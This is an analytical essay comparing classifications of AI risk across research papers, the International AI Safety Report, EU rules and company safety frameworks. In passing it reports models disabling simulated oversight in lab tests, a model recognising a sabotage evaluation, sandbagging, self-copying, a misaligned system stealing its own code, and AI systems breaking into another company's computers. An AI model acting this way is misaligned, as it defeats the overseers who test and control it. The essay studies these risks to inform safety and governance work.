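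Critch and Tsimerman define intent broadly. In their story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate when an enemy crosses certain lines, and small violations escalate into a war that kills nearly everyone. Nobody wanted that outcome, but they count it as intentional because some people meant to kill others. Hendrycks and colleagues put a very similar war under the AI race, where the remedy is coordination between rivals. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no remedies, since those would raise political questions about who should hold power.

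### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both terms draw attention to the last step before the harm, when somebody misuses a system or a system malfunctions. Earlier steps may offer better chances to intervene.

They illustrate this with Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which on one account helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If that account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

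AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. A country feels safe from a first strike if it can hide enough missiles and submarines to hit back. If AI made these weapons easier to find, even a government with purely defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing them. This could lead to war even if neither side used AI weapons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by imagining that one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and a misuse would not have happened if the terrorist had lost interest. If the risk would be about the same whoever was in charge, they recommend looking at the incentives, much as someone studying an avalanche might ask why the slope had become so steep. They also want social scientists and historians to join the engineers, and they call for more work on international norms.

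They offered structure as a perspective to add to accident and misuse, and said that an apparent accident could have structural causes. Later writers often made it a third category, which raises the question of where to put negligence. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 Max crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the same crashes to competition.

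Shah and Dafoe were later among the authors of Google DeepMind's safety plan for AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user tells an AI system to do harm that its developer doesn't want, such as attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer doesn't want. It might give human overseers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.
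- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it will. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises among many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues split the old category of accidents into misalignment and mistakes, depending on what the AI knows. They drew the boundaries this way because different defences work in each area. A developer can treat a hostile user as an outside attacker and a misaligned model as an untrusted employee, while ordinary testing catches many mistakes. Shah and colleagues add that this "is not a categorization", because the areas leave out some risks and also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its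 own code.

The paper covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect it to work about as well for AI. It leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which one developer can't supply.

Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, which human operators rarely do, so the argument about mistakes is weaker than it looks. In Critch and Russell's example, a chatbot persuades one person to spend lunch in Central Park, and that person gets a pleasant walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park becomes dangerously crowded.

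"Knowingly" is also hard to apply. Shah and colleagues use it so broadly that it covers instinctive bias, and even cases where training has led a model to believe a harmful act is good. An investigator would need good evidence of what a model had learned before deciding whether it was misaligned or mistaken. Because Shah and colleagues define misuse as acting against the developer's wishes, their four areas also leave out developers who want to cause harm, which Yampolskiy considered the gravest danger.

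### How the catastrophe unfolds and where it ends

A scheme can also classify risks by how the disaster unfolds, regardless of who or what causes it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event causes extinction or permanent decline, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

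The standard example of a decisive disaster is a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips. It removes the people who might switch it off, then uses everything it can reach as raw material. The harm comes from one source and spreads almost everywhere unchecked. In an accumulative disaster, many ordinary AI systems each damage part of society, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile.

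Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch everyone, and fake videos are so common that people no longer trust the news. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't coordinate a response because nobody believes what they say. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

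The theory explains well how harms that people usually treat as ethical issues could contribute to an existential catastrophe, and leaving them to a separate field would make little sense. It is less convincing as a contrast, because its claim is that even a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster in almost any society.

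To the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic does show how fast trouble spreads, but the world recovered from it. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring, but admits that researchers still have to work out which warning signs to watch for.

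The two types need different institutions. Decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators who watch separate sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) classifies how a catastrophe starts separately from how it ends. Its four causes are nearly the same as those of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it adds three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps comfortably, but have lost any realistic way to regain influence over civilization's future.

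Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step between start and end needs its own evidence. The harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and survivors have to fail to recover. Extinction is especially hard to establish, because people live in so many places and circumstances that even an unprecedented global disaster might leave some alive. By this standard, Kasirzadeh's story gives a plausible route to a terrible collapse but much less reason to think the collapse would be permanent. The method is good for finding the weakest step in any argument of this kind, but it doesn't produce a probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim one.

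*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts risks into five areas of impact: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. It excludes military uses. Its example of a risk to the integrity of information is a fake video that appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's 2025 presidential election.

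Somebody presumably made that video on purpose, so it would fit equally well under misuse. The five areas don't follow one rule. Misuse is a cause, critical systems are a place where harm happens, and "catastrophic" is a degree of severity. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that one incident often involves several areas. Its advice on priorities is clearer than its categories. It recommends containing harms that spread quickly, monitoring those that build up slowly, and testing for irreversible ones before release.

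### Arguments instead of causes

The research group AI Impacts collected reasons for believing in the danger, without trying to classify its causes. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) sets out each argument in steps, with a few objections:

- Competent non-aligned agents: people build highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human welfare.
- Second species: AI comes to dominate people as people dominate other animals.
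- Loss of control via inferiority: AI makes better decisions, so people hand over most of them.
- Loss of control via speed: events move too fast for people to make real choices.
- Human non-alignment: AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic.
- Catastrophic tools: AI speeds up the invention and spread of other dangerous technologies.
- Powerful black boxes: nobody understands how the systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm.
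- Multi-agent dynamics: AI intensifies competition that leaves everyone worse off.
- Large impacts: AI will change a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks.
- Expert opinion: the median member of several expert groups puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at between 0.4% and 5%.

The format makes it easy to see where people disagree. One premise of the second-species argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better. One objection is that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't come to dominate them. Another is that human power comes more from culture, meaning knowledge that people store and pass on, than from individual brains. This second objection may not weaken the argument much, since AI systems can copy their knowledge almost instantly and would probably be good at culture too.

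AI Impacts notes that several of the arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lead to the same scenario through different concepts, so their probabilities shouldn't be added together. Another of the ten, expert opinion, isn't a pathway at all. One reader complained that a taxonomy is only worth having if people can use it, and that this one didn't show how the remedies differed. Another, commenting on the LessWrong version, was worried about AI but found none of the ten a very good explanation of why. A later survey tested how persuasive people found the arguments.

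*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) derives a tidier classification from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of these is false. The first is false if scientific obstacles keep AI weak or governments ban the research. The second is false if powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. We can then ask anyone who feels confident about the future which of these four they expect. The scheme works less well for the slow accumulation of harm that Kasirzadeh describes, which doesn't need extremely powerful AI.

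### What to blame, and what to do about it

Most schemes that sort by cause separate harm that somebody wants from harm that nobody wants, and most of the researchers behind them admit that real cases fall into several categories. Critch and Russell put each case in one category, but only because they ask their questions in order and stop at the first answer that settles it. Researchers disagree more seriously about which cause matters most.

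A 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian shows why this matters. Turchin and Denkenberger, writing soon afterwards, cited the safety driver who wasn't watching the road as a case of human error. They also argued that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it. For this crash, they recommended making the AI better at recognizing pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, drawing on later investigations, reported that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that a jerky ride would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit. Better pedestrian recognition would have done little to address these problems.

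The structural account seems better here, because incentives explain why turning off the brake was tempting, and a regulator can change them for every company at once. It goes too far if it implies that nobody was at fault, since other companies also faced competition and particular people at Uber made the decision.

Where intent is the main cause, the obvious measures are criminal law and limits on who can use dangerous models. But which measures work also depends on who has the intent. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) separates small groups with biological or cyber weapons from powerful actors who use AI to seize control. Checking customers' identities may stop a lone terrorist, but not a government that owns the model. Where the main cause is the AI itself, the work falls to the researchers who train and monitor it. Where it is the setting, one careful company can't do much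 alone, so the remedy has to bind its rivals too.

These remedies can also work against one another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current methods for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an obedient system also obeys malicious people. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, but for now they recommend making models harder to manipulate, developing controls that limit what AI systems can do and, above all, good governance.

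## Which risks do official reports, European rules and company policies list?

Researchers can classify AI risks by any principle they find useful, but institutions have less freedom. Governments that commission a joint report have to be able to accept its categories, a regulator's categories create duties, and a company that lists a risk in its safety policy promises to do something about it. Lists that carry heavier obligations tend to be shorter, and the risks they leave out are mostly those that nobody can trace to one model or one user.

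### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. General-purpose AI means systems, such as chatbots, that can do many different tasks. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the series, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers kept control of the content. The report contains no policy recommendations.

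The report comes in three lengths: a full text of about 150 pages before the references, an extended summary for policymakers, and a three-page executive summary. Two shorter updates also appeared between the first edition and the second. The full text covers eight risks:

| Category | Risk | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | fake content and crime | in a survey in ten countries, 2.2% of people said someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without consent |
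| Malicious use | influence and manipulation | in experiments, AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing |
| Malicious use | cyberattacks | in one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
| Malicious use | biological and chemical weapons | in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices |
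| Malfunctions | unreliability | AI systems invent facts and write faulty code |
| Malfunctions | loss of control | in a laboratory, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight |
| Systemic risks | effects on jobs | four months after ChatGPT's release, writers on one freelance platform were earning 5.2% less |
| Systemic risks | loss of human autonomy | after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided |

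These risks range from loneliness among users of companion apps to the possible extinction of humanity, because Bengio and colleagues chose risks that arise at the frontier of AI ability, whatever their scale. The evidence is generally weakest for the largest risks, where a policymaker would most want it. Researchers can count fake pornographic videos, but for loss of control they rely on laboratory tests and theory.

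The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. A later edition dropped these subjects after a long consultation, partly to complement the work of a new UN scientific panel.

The treatment of loss of control is a good example of how people who disagree can still write a text together. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result, and others think the whole scenario is implausible. Instead of settling on a probability, Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for the worst cases:

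- AI systems have abilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans.
- They have a propensity to use those abilities that way, either because they are misaligned or because somebody tells them to.
- People deploy them where they can do damage, for example with access to power grids or permission to run code and move money.

Someone who expects disaster and someone who finds the idea silly can both check these conditions as the technology changes.

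Bengio and colleagues say that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Loss of control, for example, counts as a malfunction even if a person deliberately orders a system to escape. The section on loss of control covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine their overseers. "Passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many decisions, falls partly under human autonomy, which is in a different category.

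The AI race is not listed as one of the eight risks, though Hendrycks and colleagues thought it the most likely route to an existential catastrophe. Competition appears instead in the chapter on risk management, as a pressure that leads developers to trade safety for speed. This may be because rival governments find it easier to accept that rushing makes safety harder than to accept that their own rivalry is the danger.

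The evidence stops in December 2025, and the passage on loss of control is now the most outdated. According to it, AI systems had shown the relevant abilities only in rudimentary forms, in specific laboratory settings. Since then, AI systems have used some of these abilities on another company's real computers, in the Hugging Face break-in.

### China's framework

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* keeps some of the subjects that the international report dropped. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing helped write it, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

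The framework sorts risks by the layer where they arise, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). Technical risks include bias and weak resistance to attack. Data risks include leaks of private information and poisoned training data, which somebody has tampered with to corrupt the model. Application risks include the misuse of critical infrastructure, and wider social risks include disinformation, crime and weapons. Each layer has its own technical measures and governance tools.

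This arrangement is sensible for engineers, who can see which part of a system to fix. It is less helpful for picking out the catastrophes, since help with a weapon is in the same group as a false news story. Version 2.0 adds principles for grading risks, which are much needed in a list that mixes such different harms. The framework also calls for AI applications that avoid uncontrollable risks to human survival, but it doesn't group risks by how extreme their outcomes could be.

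### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The international report by Bengio and colleagues uses "systemic risk" for harm that results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. But the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, uses the term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whether many users cause it or only one.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with that law, which applies to developers whether or not they sign the code. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

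That chapter, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), specifies four systemic risks that every developer it covers must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: a model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
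- Harmful manipulation: a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Developers also have to look for other risks, starting from five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk in one of these areas counts as systemic if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The case for treating a risk as systemic is stronger if the harm would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to cause further harm.

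The two meanings of "systemic risk" lead to different classifications of the same danger. If a chatbot helps a terrorist culture a pathogen, the international report classifies that as malicious use and the Code as a systemic risk. If AI puts millions of people out of work, the international report classifies that as systemic, but the Code doesn't include it among its four listed risks. A developer might add unemployment through the Code's wider search for risks, but would have to show that it came specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, even though ordinary software can also replace clerks. A company can therefore truthfully say it has assessed its model's systemic risks under the Code without having considered jobs at all.

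The open search is a good idea because it allows for dangers that nobody foresaw in 2025. Its weakness is that the company wanting to sell the model is the first to decide whether a new risk belongs on the list.

### What the companies list

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy for severe risks from its most advanced models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Companies usually make if-then commitments, in which they promise to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if it can do a certain dangerous thing.

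In May 2026 OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework*, with its three tracked categories, was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and now deals with it through other means, including its rules for how models should behave and limits on using its products for political campaigning. A secondary group of research categories covers nuclear and radiological weapons and four abilities related to loss of control: working alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, copying itself, and undermining safeguards.

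OpenAI's framework also addresses loss of control through its cybersecurity category, though the category's name doesn't suggest this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That makes some sense, since a model trying to escape would need to be good at breaking into computers.

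Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sorts risks into two main groups. Misuse covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other group combines misalignment with machine-learning research, because AI that speeds up AI research could make several other dangers worse at once. A model reaches the strictest threshold if it could replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The April 2026 version also added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm. Google was still using these levels to assess a new model in October, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

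| Danger | Bengio and colleagues | *Safety and Security Chapter* | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | malicious use | specified | tracked | misuse |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | no heading | specified | under research | misuse |
| Cyberattack | malicious use | specified | tracked | misuse |
| Manipulation | malicious use | specified | outside the framework | misuse, exploratory |
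| Misalignment and loss of control | malfunction | specified | related abilities under research | joined to AI research |
| Automated AI research | no heading | a source of loss of control | tracked | joined to misalignment |
| Lost jobs | systemic | not specified | no category | no category |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its policy the most. At the end of 2025 the policy listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous AI research, with cyber operations under assessment. More dangerous models were supposed to fall under a stricter "AI Safety Level". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level.

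Anthropic restructured its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The July version, which was still current in early December, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and relies heavily on published risk reports, with rules for outside review. The safety levels remain in an appendix. The risk reports now have a separate section on misalignment, and the policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

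### Why the lists follow what companies can test

An if-then commitment is only useful if someone can tell when its condition has been met. Google DeepMind therefore identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities it would need for each, which it calls a "critical capability level". For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

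Testers then look for signs that a model is getting close to the level. If it crosses an alert threshold, the company makes a response plan. If it reaches the level, the company has to make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public.

Companies can't apply this procedure to mass unemployment. No particular answer from a chatbot causes it, and there is no obvious minimum ability a model would need to cause it. It depends on how fast employers adopt AI, whether new kinds of work appear and what governments do, most of which happens after a model's release. A company could forecast these effects, but it couldn't detect them by testing a model in a laboratory or prevent them by teaching the model to refuse certain requests.

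The method favours dangers with an outside attacker and a recognisable technical skill, and deals poorly with the developer's own conduct. Google DeepMind considers misuse by insiders and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Those measures may stop a rogue employee, but they would do little about a decision by the people who run the company.

Companies sometimes leave out risks even when they can be tested. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, although psychologists can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind. The European Code and Google DeepMind both list manipulation, though Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory. Companies looking at much the same evidence can reach different conclusions about which harms are severe enough to include.

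### Is a short list good enough?

The best argument for a short list is that companies have acted on it. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for a novice making a biological weapon. The threshold was specific enough for a test result to trigger extra safeguards, which a general promise to avoid harming society probably wouldn't have done. Companies with short lists can also address other risks. Google DeepMind presents its framework as an addition to Google's other safety work, and OpenAI still investigates people who use its products for influence campaigns.

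Critics can reply that the other work lacks the same force, because a risk outside the framework has no threshold that could delay a release. Bengio and colleagues note that company frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to intimate images made without consent, though both are prominent risks. Some companies do list a wider range of risks. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale in its framework, and the AI company Cohere includes child sexual exploitation and harm from ordinary use.

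Companies can also change their lists when they like. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but it replaced that rule in the 2025 revision. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and new attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

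Even the risks on the list are hard to test for. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model generated reasoning that the task might be a test of whether it would sabotage itself. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. METR, an independent evaluation group, met a similar difficulty in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

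The most serious objection concerns competition. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind recognises this problem and says that some protections will work only if the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Both companies treat competition as a reason to adjust their safeguards, but neither has a threshold for competition itself.

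One company can hardly be expected to set such a threshold alone, so the omission is forgivable in a company policy. It matters more if legislators copy the list. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and the Code's four risks closely resemble what developers were already testing for. Unlike a single company, governments can collect employment figures, investigate a merger or impose the same safeguards on every developer at once, and none of these measures requires a test that a model can pass or fail.

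## What do the overviews leave out?

The best evidence on what overviews of AI risk cover is *The AI risk repository*, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland have updated since 2024. The March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. It includes every kind of AI risk, from biased hiring software to human extinction, so it shows which subjects come up often and which rarely do. Several of the rarely raised subjects are probably still important.

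### How the repository works

Slattery and colleagues wanted to reduce confusion over what words mean. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government using AI to watch people, and these problems have different remedies.

They searched academic databases and preprint sites in April 2024, followed up citations and asked experts for suggestions, and found 17,288 documents. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and put the documents most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945, when relevant documents had stopped appearing, then read 91 in full and kept 43. Another 31 were added later on experts' recommendations. They excluded documents that weren't in English and, in general, those about a single industry or kind of risk.

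The team copied each risk word for word into a database, then sorted the risks using best-fit synthesis, in which researchers start with an existing classification and change its categories until all the material fits. The team started with Yampolskiy's grid for causes and, for kinds of harm, a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. That taxonomy had no category for races between developers or for AI systems that fail or pursue the wrong goals.

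The resulting causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk.

| Question | Answers, as shares of the risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes it? | an AI system's 42%, people's 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Intent: is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | yes 35%, no 35%, otherwise unclear |
| Timing: when does it happen? | after release 62%, before release 13%, both or unclear 25% |

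The small share for dangers before release looks like a blind spot after the Hugging Face break-in.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of hazard or harm into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The percentages show the share of frameworks that mention each one.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (70%) | unfair discrimination 63%, toxic content 33%, unequal performance across groups 16% |
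| Privacy and security (67%) | loss of privacy 56%, security weaknesses in AI systems 34% |
| Misinformation (47%) | false information 37%, loss of a shared reality 16% |
| Malicious actors and misuse (73%) | cyberattacks and weapons 60%, disinformation and surveillance 51%, fraud and manipulation 37% |
| Human-computer interaction (52%) | loss of human agency 34%, overreliance 33% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (77%) | inequality and worse jobs 44%, power centralization 41%, environmental harm 38%, devalued human effort 32%, governance failure 27%, competitive dynamics 21% |
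| AI system safety, failures and limitations (78%) | unreliability 56%, goals that conflict with people's 49%, lack of transparency 30%, dangerous capabilities 26%, interactions among AI systems 7%, AI welfare and rights 3% |

A typical framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most comprehensive covers 20. Only about one in five frameworks mentions competitive dynamics, the danger that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

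### What laws and policies cover

*The MIT AI Governance Map*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, applies the same 24 subdomains to more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents in AGORA, CSET's legal archive. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced the latest version in April. A language model rates the documents. CSET reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents in a pilot.

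According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the documents most often cover security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliability, privacy and transparency. They least often cover AI welfare, interactions among AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. Researchers raise power centralization fairly often, in 41% of the repository's frameworks, but lawmakers mostly leave it out.

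These results are rough. Most of the documents are American and federal, and the model tends to report coverage wherever a text discusses governance. According to a note on an older dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model had misinterpreted "governance failure", so that category's high rank means little. A smaller study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, supports these results on society and the economy. It scored 21 laws, policies and company frameworks from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks, and found the economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The average score was 0.64.

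### What a count can't show

The 74 frameworks are not independent of one another. Three are successive works by Weidinger and colleagues, two are versions of one safety benchmark, and two are early editions of the report that Bengio chairs. Many other writers had presumably read these before drawing up their own lists, so a risk can become common in the literature because one influential paper mentioned it.

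The coding also misses some of what the overviews cover. One reviewer placed each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, keeping close to the original wording. By this count, Hendrycks and colleagues cover six subdomains and Critch and Russell four. Neither overview is counted as covering interactions among AI systems, although both discuss the Flash Crash, and Critch and Russell devote a whole category to harm that no single creator causes. That subdomain was added late, and the five frameworks that count towards its 7% are all among the last 14 in the list, so the true figure is probably higher.

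Because the search mostly excluded works about a single kind of risk, a subject could look neglected even if specialists have written a lot about it.

### How likely is each danger?

The repository doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, and most overviews of catastrophic risk don't give likelihoods either. Hendrycks and colleagues give none, and Bengio and colleagues don't give one for loss of control because experts disagree so widely. That is a reasonable defence, but a reader who sees four dangers covered in chapters of similar length may well assume that the dangers are similar in size.

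Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to fill the gap. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about the repository's 24 subdomains. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's reasons and could change their answers. They estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 both if governments and companies carried on as before and if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity.

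| Risk | Frameworks that mention it | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 60% | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 37% | 12.8% | 5–10% |

How often people mention a risk is evidently a poor guide to how much it worries experts.

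The table's one-in-five chance of catastrophe covers more than mass death. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter standard, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date.

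The rows also overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, would fit at least two rows. The order of the rows is uncertain too, because the uncertainty range for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%). I'd trust the figures as a sign that these risks belong in an overview, but not for much more.

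### Three dangers that are easy to miss

Some dangers do appear in the overviews, but under headings where few readers would look for them. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence because nothing depends on them any more. Others are a small group using AI to seize power and the harm that many AI systems can cause together when each seems safe alone.

| Overview | Gradual disempowerment | Seizure of power | Many AI systems |
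|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | part of the AI race | part of malicious use | part of the AI race ("flash war") |
| Critch and Russell | the Production Web story | at most, weaponization by a state | diffusion of responsibility |
| Chin | a category of its own | no category | a feature of gradual loss of control |
| Bengio and colleagues | partly, under human autonomy | no heading | no heading |
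| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | no category | no category | no category |

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of civilization without any AI system rebelling. In its account, governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these institutions need people to function. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, the institutions lose a reason to look after people.

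American workers receive about 60% of national income as pay, and consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of GDP, largely determines what companies produce. Competition between companies spreads automation even if few people want it. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and so less influence over what gets produced. They might still live well on investments or state payments while a growing share of the economy serves AI. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities.

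Governments that live on taxes from their citizens have to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. Oil states depend on them less and often answer to them less, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might go the same way. (Norway is an oil state and a healthy democracy, so the outcome isn't automatic. But Norway still needs Norwegians to do most of its work.)

An ideology that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it, which has put a crude limit on how harmful culture can become. AI systems that write and spread ideas themselves could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models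 from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm, but it persists partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

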